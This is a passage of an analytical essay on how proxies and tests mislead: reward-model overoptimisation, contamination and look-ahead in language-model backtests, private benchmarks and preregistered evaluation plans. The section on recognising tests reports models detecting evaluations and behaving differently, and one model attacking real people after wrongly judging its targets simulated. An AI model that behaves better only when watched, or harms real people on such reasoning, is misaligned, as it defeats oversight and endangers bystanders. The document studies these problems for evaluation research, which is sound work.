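Returns fell more after publication for predictors with higher original returns. This could be because those predictors attracted the most traders or because luck had inflated their original returns the most. McLean and Pontiff also found that the remaining returns were higher in stocks that are risky or hard to trade. This is better evidence that trading reduced the returns, because investors have more difficulty exploiting a known pattern in those stocks. Someone who had used only the second period as a holdout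 would have corrected for most of the luck but still expected nearly twice the return that investors later got.

### Stopping early and limiting distance

If harm begins only at high optimisation pressure, a developer can stop before reaching that point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in small simulated environments with known true rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation increased.

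They also derived a stopping rule with a guarantee. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest. Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction must raise the true reward if φ + θ is below 90°. Training should therefore stop when

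proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × largest possible gain per unit of distance

With θ = 30°, training continues as long as each step gains at least half as much as the best possible step of that length. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops training once any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

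The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper bound. If θ is too small, the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule. The developer can't reliably estimate θ by watching the original policy, which may never reach the situations where the proxy is wrong.

A more common safeguard is to penalise or limit the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the reference but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

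Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that KL penalties can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a trillion of the reference policy's answers mistakenly gets a proxy score above a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence from it of at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or 0.028. Those answers alone add at least 1,000 to its average score, although 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can improve the true goal without limit. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, but later ones may not.

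How large the limit should be depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as a choice among independent, normally distributed values. If M is now the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, K the allowed KL divergence, p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt and σ the standard deviation of quality, the gain in the goal is at most

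σ × √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

If pM is 1,000, a KL divergence above 7.6 cannot raise this bound. With 1,000 times as much data, this threshold rises to 14.5, and the largest possible gain is 38% higher. In experiments that used a large model as the source of preferences, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The amount of optimisation worth doing therefore increases with more data, but slowly.

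### Fresh labels and tests at the intended pressure

A developer can also keep the proxy up to date by collecting new human preferences on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the score by b × d × ln k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 4.2 to 7.7. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New rounds also don't remove the ordinary noise that makes a high proxy score overstate the goal at any level of optimisation pressure.

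Retraining the whole reward model in every round takes a lot of compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update only a small part of it and feed it the policy's internal states. This raised win rates on one benchmark of chat answers by 5 to 8 points. But the method takes its new training pairs from the answers the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. If the reward model prefers a bad answer, such a pair can reinforce the mistake, and only a new outside judgement would correct it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other.

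The most direct fix is to measure the goal at the optimisation pressure the developer intends to use. For best-of-n, this takes few human ratings. To test the best of 60,000 samples, a developer has to generate 60,000 answers for each prompt and score them with the proxy, but people need to rate only the winner. On the curve above, the goal score falls from 1.00 at 147 samples to 0.66 at 60,000. If the ratings of winners have a standard deviation of 1, about 140 prompts at each level would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Detecting the fall from 1.00 to 0.95 at 1,000 samples would take more than 7,000 prompts at each level, but a developer who missed it would lose little.

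For reinforcement learning, the equivalent test is to train a policy with each candidate reward model for as long as planned, then have people judge the results. Raychev and colleagues' comparison of judges shows why a shorter run or a fixed set of answers isn't enough. The test requires a full training run per candidate, and its result holds only up to the optimisation pressure tested. If the developer later trains for twice as long, or picks the best of many answers from the trained policy, the pressure again exceeds what was tested.

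## Systems that have seen the test period or can recognise it

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to forecast, as of June 2024, who will win that November's American presidential election. If the model's training data run to December 2025, it may recall the result instead of forecasting it. A model that has never seen the answers may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In both cases, a good score may not predict how the model will do in ordinary use, but the two problems need different remedies.

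### Training cutoffs and look-ahead

A language model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. Contamination means that the training data include test material or information from the test period. In a backtest, contamination usually takes the form of look-ahead, where the model uses knowledge of events that happened after the supposed forecast date.

Answers can leak into the training data even if the test questions don't appear there. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that an event that settles a question also produces news reports, and that a model trained on those reports can absorb the answer. A search for copies of the question would miss this kind of leak.

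Ren and colleagues describe several examples from finance. One model named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019, even when told to ignore later knowledge. *Profit Mirage*, another study in their survey, found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51 to 62% after the training cutoff. Markets may also have become harder to trade at that point, and comparing models over the same dates avoids this problem. ChronoGPT-Instruct is a series of models, one for each year, trained only on text published by then. Its trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. If look-ahead explains the whole difference, 54 to 62% of the unrestricted models' performance didn't depend on it. The share is higher if the restricted models were also weaker in other ways.

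Other effects can outweigh look-ahead. When Glasserman and Lin removed company names from the headlines they gave to GPT-3.5, returns within the training period rose, because distraction from the names had hurt the model's predictions more than look-ahead had helped them.

A model's cutoff date is uncertain. Ren and colleagues report that an audit of models from 2026 found their knowledge ended three to six months earlier than the vendors stated. Testing only after the stated date is still safe in this case, but comparing scores before and after that date counts some clean months as contaminated, which makes contamination look smaller than it is. The error is more dangerous when web search or further training gives a model information from after its stated cutoff.

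### LiveCodeBench and its date ranges

Naman Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench (2024) around this problem. It collects programming problems from online contests and records their release dates. Leaderboard users can select a date range, for example to include only problems released after a model's cutoff. By spring 2025 the benchmark had 1,055 problems released over 24 months.

Developers report scores on problems from different date ranges. Meta used October 2024 to February 2025 for its Llama 4 models, and Google used January to May 2025 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is reasonable because a model with a later training cutoff needs a later start date, but the resulting scores aren't comparable. DeepSeek reported that its R1 model solved 65.9% of problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and later reported 63.5% for the same model on a range that ended in May 2025.

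Selectable dates also let developers once again choose the window in which their model scores best. Twenty-four months contain 300 ranges of whole months. A four-month range holds about 176 problems on average, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A developer who tried several ranges could therefore gain a few points from noise. The fair comparison scores every model on the same problems, all released after the latest of the models' cutoffs. This leaves little data, only about 130 problems if one of the models has a cutoff at the end of January 2025.

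### Why a drop at the cutoff is ambiguous

The standard check for contamination is to compare scores before and after the cutoff and treat a drop as a sign that the model had memorised earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie show that scores can drop even when the model has seen none of the answers. They tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each model's questions by date. Measured against the forecasts of a human crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half.

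The likely reason is that, even without leakage, a model's knowledge is more relevant to the weeks just after its cutoff than to events a year later, just as a person who stopped reading the news in January would forecast February better than December. Leakage also depends on distance from the cutoff, so it produces a similar pattern.

More questions would not help. Zhang and Stadie use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Write

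measured loss = honest loss − leakage

where the honest loss is what the model would have scored with legitimate knowledge only. After the cutoff, leakage is zero. Before it, the data reveal only the difference. If the average measured loss before the cutoff is 0.15, the honest loss could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85. A model whose scores stay flat across the cutoff may also have leaked, if its honest performance would have been worse on the older questions.

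A small amount of leaked information can do much of the damage. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the loss becomes

honest loss × (1 − w)²

If the forecast without leakage is 40% for an event that happened, the loss is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the loss falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction from complete memorisation. If the leakage-free forecast is 90%, even complete memorisation reduces the loss by only 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on questions with surprising, widely reported outcomes, which are often the questions where a good forecaster would be most valuable.

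### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

Zhang and Stadie solve this by using information from outside the backtest, such as the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the loss exactly at that date is evidence of leakage.

The other source is a control model that has not seen the outcomes but whose performance changes with time in the same way. Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.14 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same questions. Recency accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's rise and leakage for the other 0.02, so the adjusted loss before the cutoff is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. For a score where higher is better, such as the share of problems solved, the analyst subtracts the leakage instead.

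The adjustment's accuracy depends on how well the control matches the tested model. A weak control that knows little about recent events shows little recency, so too much of the tested model's rise looks like leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they used a well-matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they replaced that control with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

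They checked the method by deliberately planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. The first copy's advantage grew from zero on questions without such documents to 0.063 on questions with 64 documents each. A single document added about 0.01.

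The jump at the planted cutoff was 0.052 in the copy with the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy also learned to favour "no", which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger. An analyst who subtracted the whole jump from the score would have overcorrected.

Zhang and Stadie used LiveCodeBench as a positive control, a case where other evidence of contamination already existed. Compared with models with 2025 cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant fall at any of the five other dates tested. Zhang and Stadie report these as changes at the cutoff and don't use them to correct scores on all earlier problems, because the coding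 data didn't support the extra assumption this requires.

Among newer models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 questions fell on one side of that date. A second comparison, with other companies' models as controls, gave 0.034, which was not significant. Five models that looked contaminated on the standard check showed no significant leakage after adjustment. But those tests would probably have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.10, and most of the planted effects were that small.

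### The same sources with rewritten questions

The drop also depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics preprints published over 26 months. Across eight models, accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after the training cutoff. They then blanked out terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. On these questions, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff.

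They repeated the exercise on the first 400 LiveCodeBench problems, using a model to rewrite each problem so that the same solution still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on the original problems, but it disappeared on the rewritten ones.

The drop vanished on the rewritten problems, which suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising the original wording. If the later problems had simply needed harder algorithms, their rewritten versions should have been harder too. The jumps that Zhang and Stadie found in the same benchmark fit this explanation.

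The absence of a drop in accuracy after the cutoff doesn't show that the rewritten questions are free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones, even though the training data were equally contaminated in both cases. Other trends can also hide a drop. Zhang and colleagues can't explain why accuracy rose after the cutoff, but suggest that recent preprints may include more trivial results. If so, easier questions could have offset some loss of memorised knowledge.

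A drop alone could therefore come from memorised answers, ageing knowledge or harder questions. A flat line could come from a clean test, leakage on both sides of the date, or leakage cancelled out by another trend. The pattern in the positive control is much harder to explain without leakage, because each model's success rate fell at its own cutoff, relative to other models on the same problems, and at no other date.

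### Recognising a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected emissions tests. Official tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds, so they looked unlike normal driving. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same result.

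Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests and training itself often resembles a test.

Recent models frequently raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes work in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models.

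A model can treat a situation as a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examined internal readouts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

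If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. If these runs are like ordinary use, the harmful rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognises 900 of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the harmful rate rises to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the test can't establish an upper limit for ordinary use.

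Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively in safety tests than newer models did, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware that they were being evaluated. Either would improve their test scores, so the scores can't show which explanation is right, just as backtest scores can't separate recency from leakage.

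Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when the model thinks it is being tested. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a test could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

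### Live tests and frozen evidence

The most reliable protection against look-ahead is live evaluation, which tests a system on events that happen after it makes its predictions. *Time Travel Is Cheating* (2025) introduced DeepFund, in which language models manage a simulated fund in real time using current market data. Most earlier tests of trading agents, including the long re-tests with FINSABER, had used historical prices. DeepFund's first evaluation covered nine leading models, and even DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money.

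That evaluation lasted only about a month, in March and April 2025, when share prices fell sharply after the United States announced new tariffs. With 24 trading days, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.2, so the results are very weak evidence of which model trades best. A live test can't use old data to cover a longer period, and by the time it has run for five years, the models in it are obsolete. It is also uncontaminated for only one generation of models, because later ones may train on the outcomes.

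A less demanding design fixes the evidence at a cutoff date and scores predictions against later outcomes. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models information about computational linguistics papers from 2021 to 2024 and asked them, for example, which of four papers from 2025 would have the most citations. The models worked offline, so they could not look up the answers. But the citation counts date from October 2025, and a model trained on later text may have seen signs of which papers did well. The paper also included forecasts of next year's benchmark records, which nobody could score until those records existed.

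### Private tasks as a game

An evaluator can also keep the tasks secret, which prevents developers from training on the answers and makes it harder for them to specialise in the kinds of task on the test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse the second benefit as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

Many tasks matter to society, to different degrees, but the evaluator knows only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, and the developer then builds a model to maximise the expected score before the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer does best by maximising average performance over all the tasks that might be on it.

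Suppose ten tasks matter equally, the evaluator can test only four of them, and a developer has 10 units of effort. Let performance on a task equal the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluator publishes the list of four, the developer spends 2.5 units on each, and average performance over all ten tasks is 0.63. If the list is private and the developer thinks any of the ten tasks could be on it, the developer does best by spending 1 unit on each, which raises the average to 1 and improves performance on the six tasks the evaluator can't test.

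This works only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator has. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most

4 × R × (distance between the developer's beliefs and the true weights)

where R is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, and the distance runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound says nothing once the distance reaches 0.25.

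Repeating the test reveals the evaluator's list. Suppose the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and then publishes them. The variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks, so more tasks give a more precise result. But after t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks. If N tasks matter and the developer starts with correct beliefs, the bound on the loss becomes

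4 × R × kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks and scores between 0 and 1, this guarantee rules nothing out once 134 tasks have been revealed. Reaching that point takes 17 rounds at eight tasks per round, or 134 rounds at one. But using fewer tasks makes each round's score noisier. For tasks that a model passes half the time, the standard error is 0.18 with eight tasks and 0.5 with one.

New questions of the same type don't solve this. LiveCodeBench adds new problems, which protects it against memorised answers, but they all come from programming contests. A developer can improve the score by specialising in contest problems, even if users mostly want help with large existing programs. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should change the distribution of tasks, using user-reported failures and audits of neglected skills to find what is missing. This makes the developer's knowledge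 of the old tasks less useful. In their simulations with 400 tasks based on a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing under a fixed distribution, but rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected gaps.

They also derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks per round. If the evaluator replaces a share ρ of the distribution each round, and a = ρN is larger than σ², it is

k = σ × a / (√a − σ)

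With 400 tasks, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 3.4 tasks. With ρ = 0.2 it gives 4.7, because faster correction lets the evaluator reveal more. These numbers are too small for most leaderboards. The rule weights variance and the bound on the loss equally, but an evaluator who has to rank close competitors would need far more precision.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors or bias, and writing new tasks is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

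### Tests that resemble ordinary use

A system can still recognise a private or live test as a test. Volkswagen's software would have worked even if the regulator had kept the schedule of speeds secret, as long as the car was still tested on rollers. The difference between the cars' laboratory and road emissions became known after researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted 5 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides.

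For AI systems, the closest equivalent is to measure behaviour in actual use. This avoids an artificial setting, but any harm it finds has already happened, and harmful acts may be too rare or too well hidden to count. AISI also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers can instead build tests from real requests and realistic files, then compare the results with those from more obviously artificial versions of the same tasks. A large difference would show that recognising a test affects how the system behaves.

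A small difference is harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises 95% of artificial runs and 90% of realistic ones, it will misbehave in 0.25% of the artificial runs and 0.5% of the realistic ones. Both rates look reassuringly low, and developers would need about 9,400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

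Developers who knew that the model didn't recognise 10% of the realistic runs could divide 0.5% by 10% to recover the true rate of 5%. But the result is very sensitive to the recognition rate. If the model had recognised 98% of the runs instead of 90%, the same 0.5% would imply a rate of 25% in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

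## Fixing the evaluation plan in advance and reporting it

A researcher who can choose between two outcomes, two end dates and two rules for handling patients who drop out has eight possible analyses. If these were independent, a worthless treatment would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level 34% of the time. Real analyses share data, so the actual rate is lower, but still above 5%. Preregistration brings it back to 5% because the researcher writes down one analysis before seeing any results and deposits it in a dated record that nobody can alter.

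The plan should name the goal as well as the proxy, so that nobody can later present a gain on the proxy as success. It should set start and end dates for every outcome, because a trial like VIGOR can otherwise count benefits for longer than harms. It should list the candidates or limit how many a search may try, since corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio depend on that number. Its stopping rule should set when the researcher will look at the results, or specify a confidence sequence. The plan should define how to count people who drop out and which cases to exclude, because drop-outs can become a reason to shorten the analysis afterwards, as they did for G.D. Searle with CLASS. It should also state which result would count as failure.

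### An audit of 91 trading papers

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Henry Zhang, 2026) is a preregistered study of how well papers on language-model trading support their results. It covers 91 papers from a collection of 233. Before examining any of them in detail, Zhang fixed the list of papers, ten questions to answer about each one, the analysis program and five predictions. Language models then read the papers and answered the questions. They had to support each answer with a quotation, which a program checked against the text. A second coder answered the questions again for 18 of the papers without seeing the first answers.

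Sixteen papers contained no trading test. The table gives the results for the other 75.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% report how many strategies they tried, and fewer than 5% adjust for it | 40% and 9% | failed |
| The median test period is 12 months or less | 12 months | passed |
| Shorter tests go with higher Sharpe ratios | correlation of −0.10 in 13 papers (p = 0.36) | failed |
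| Where the test may overlap the model's training data, most papers don't address this | 50 of 51 papers | passed |
| Papers that model trading costs report lower Sharpe ratios | medians of 1.62 (11 papers) and 3.46 (2 papers), p = 0.10 | failed |

The median of 12 months only just met the prediction of "12 months or less". If the plan had said "short" instead, the verdict would have been open to argument. Over 12 months, the median headline Sharpe ratio of 2.0 would be only about two standard errors above zero, even if the researchers had tried only one strategy.

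Some of the 50 papers that did not control for overlap do mention the problem. Zhang's totals imply that between 26 and 30 of the 51 never mention it. The prediction therefore holds whether we count all the papers that did not control for overlap or only those that never mention it, though by a much smaller margin in the second case. Only six of the 75 papers used live evaluation. Half deducted no trading costs, and only five deducted costs, controlled for leakage and counted trials.

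The first prediction failed partly because some papers count repeated runs of one strategy as trials. Of 23 reported counts, 13 were of such runs, each with a different random seed. Those runs measure how much the strategy's results vary, but not how many strategies the researchers searched. Excluding these counts lowers the 40% to 23%, still more than Zhang predicted.

The two predictions about Sharpe ratios failed for lack of data. Zhang had decided to use only ratios stated in an abstract or conclusion, and just 13 papers had a usable one. With so few, the correlation would have had to be about −0.48 to be significant. A broader definition would have brought in more papers, but Zhang had not registered one and so did not report results based on one. This was right at that stage, but a quick count of the abstracts beforehand would have shown that the tests were too weak to be worth registering.

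Zhang proposes that every paper on language-model trading should report six things:

1. the dates of the test and the number of assets
2. the model, its training cutoff and whether the test comes after it
3. the assumed trading costs, and the cost at which the gain would vanish
4. the number of strategies, prompts or settings tried
5. a statistic that corrects for that number
6. a comparison with a benchmark or a suitably matched null strategy

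The percentages describe one curated collection and may not hold for the whole field. The quotation check proves the quoted words exist, but a language model can still misjudge what they mean. The two coders also disagreed on about one paper in ten for the more subjective questions. Zhang sells research tools in this area and so has an interest in finding other people's methods poor. The three failed predictions are some evidence against bias, and anyone can check the published answers and quotations.

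### What documents about AI models disclose

A similar study looked at reports of AI test scores. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a model can get answers without the ability a test is meant to measure:

- direct: the test questions were in its training data
- derivative: the training data included the documents from which someone wrote the questions
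- temporal: the training data included the later outcome that a question asks about
- distributional: the questions are new, but follow a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the reasoning
- acquired: the model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web

Keeping a test private blocks only the first route. The last route depends on what a model could access during a given run, so a test's designers can't rule it out for everyone who uses the test.

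Two outside coders recorded what each of 38 documents disclosed about one test score. They used eight fields, which covered these five routes, results for subgroups, how the test was run (including the number of attempts), and whether others could generate new questions. Only 13% of the documents fully described how the test was run, and none addressed all five routes. None of the twelve system cards, which developers publish with new models, gave full details in any field. However, the coders looked only at the first score in each document, and a system card may cover dozens of tests.

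The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured this with a version of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight fields, compared with 0.84 when one coder coded some of the same documents again. Observed agreement averaged 0.76 over the fields, but chance alone would have given 0.69, because most documents lack the relevant information and two careless coders would both usually record "absent".

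A low kappa therefore matters more for some fields than for others. Both coders found almost nothing on derivative contamination, and the share of documents with full details is zero whichever coder is right. For acquired contamination, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 45%, depending on how the disputes are settled. Many of those disputes were about whether the field applied. We can be fairly confident that full disclosure is rare, but most of the exact percentages are uncertain.

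Only one of the three registered predictions held. One that failed was that system cards would describe how a test was run more often than papers that introduce benchmarks do. The rate was 0% for system cards and 21% for the papers.

### Who holds the sealed data and who may change the plan

A researcher who can open the outcome data at any time can't prove that the plan came first. Giving the data to a custodian with no stake in the result is safer. The researcher registers the analysis program and sends it to the custodian, who runs it on the sealed data and returns only the results named in the plan. The custodian logs the date of the run and any later requests, so readers can see how many times the data were analyzed.

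The custodian has seen the outcomes and may favour a change that helps one side, so someone who understands the study but has not seen the outcomes should approve changes to the plan instead. Angulo and colleagues divided the roles in a similar way. The two coders worked separately, and an author who had coded nothing saved the agreement statistics and then settled their 98 disputes. Because this author knew the predictions, the team also published the rates that each coder's answers alone would have given.

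The researchers' plan allowed one amendment after a pilot, provided they gave it a new version number, explained it and recoded the nine pilot documents. They made the amendment but skipped the recoding for lack of time and money. They reported this, so readers can judge how much the omission matters. The rate of full disclosure of controls against acquired contamination is 5% with the pilot documents and 0% without them.

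Researchers sometimes have to change an analysis after seeing the results. Zhang's program first selected papers for the overlap prediction by the wrong criterion, which guaranteed a result of 100%. Zhang corrected the program to match the plan and kept the first output. A ban on late changes would have preserved the error, so a plan should allow them if the researcher dates each change, explains it and reports the results with and without it.

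Where the researcher deposits the plan also matters. Zhang used version control, which records successive versions of files, while Angulo and colleagues used a public registry. The registry is stronger evidence that the plan was fixed in advance, since an author can rewrite a private version history.

### Range of validity and triggers for retesting

A test report should list the conditions the test covered, including the dates, the population, the version of the system and the optimisation pressure, and say when the claim lapses. One approach is to give dates and another is to set conditions, and publications by METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, illustrate both. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument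 that its finding of very low risk for two models would also apply to future models within a specified scope.

When to run a new test depends on why the first one gave a good result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based mainly on limited capabilities loses its main support when a much more capable model arrives, even if the safeguards and training stay the same.

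If capability grows steadily, an evaluator can turn such a trigger into a date. Suppose an assessment holds until a model can complete tasks 50% longer than it can now, and this length doubles every four months. The assessment then lasts

4 × log₂(1.5) = 2.3 months

METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after the date to which the company's claim referred. With these invented numbers, the assessment would have expired before the review came out. An expiry date is only a fallback, because capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report.

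A capability trigger also requires a test that can still measure capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capability. An evaluator should treat such a result as a trigger too, since the test can no longer show whether a model has passed the threshold.

People can disagree about whether a trigger has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The plan should therefore name who decides, and require a retest when the answer is unclear.

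Incidents in ordinary use should also prompt a retest. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that it was very low, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. A major incident would therefore weaken the evidence for that conclusion.

### A model protocol

Imagine a company whose AI assistant answers questions about American tax returns. The company wants the assistant to write 16 drafts of each answer and send the one that an automatic rater scores highest. The score is a proxy for the company's goal, which is that the customer's problem is still solved a month later.

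| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to send the highest-scoring of 16 drafts instead of a single draft |
| Goal | The customer confirms on day 30 that the problem is solved |
| Proxy | The score from version 3 of the rater |
| Candidates | This rater with 16 drafts, and no others |
| Window | Questions from 1 March to 30 June 2027, with half the customers before and half after the 15 April filing deadline |
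| Sample | 10,000 customers, split equally at random between 16 drafts and one |
| Stopping rule | One analysis on 2 August; an earlier stop only if a confidence sequence shows harm, which counts as failure |
| Exclusions | None after assignment; customers who don't reply count as unsolved |
| Pass | The 95% confidence interval for the rise in solved problems lies wholly above zero, and neither half shows a fall of more than 2 percentage points |
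| Fail | Any other result |
| Custody | An outside analyst holds the replies and runs the registered program |
| Changes | The head of research, who can't see the replies, approves and dates them; the report gives results under both plans |
| Range of validity | This assistant and rater, up to 16 drafts, American personal tax returns, until 30 June 2028 |
| Retest | A new assistant or rater, more drafts, a major change in tax law, or a fall of 3 points in a monthly check of solved problems |

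If a single draft solves half of the problems, this test has about an 85% chance of detecting a rise of 3 points. A worthless rater passes at most 2.5% of the time. The second condition, on the two halves, guards against an effect that changes at the filing deadline. For example, a rise of 10 points before the deadline and a fall of 4 points after it would average to a rise of 3 and probably satisfy the first condition, but the second condition would catch the fall about 92% of the time.

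The customer's reply is still a proxy. A customer may be satisfied on day 30 and hear from the tax office a year later that the answer was wrong. The company could have tax experts check a random sample of answers from both groups, and change the pass rule before the test begins so that it also limits the share of wrong answers.

### What a fixed plan costs

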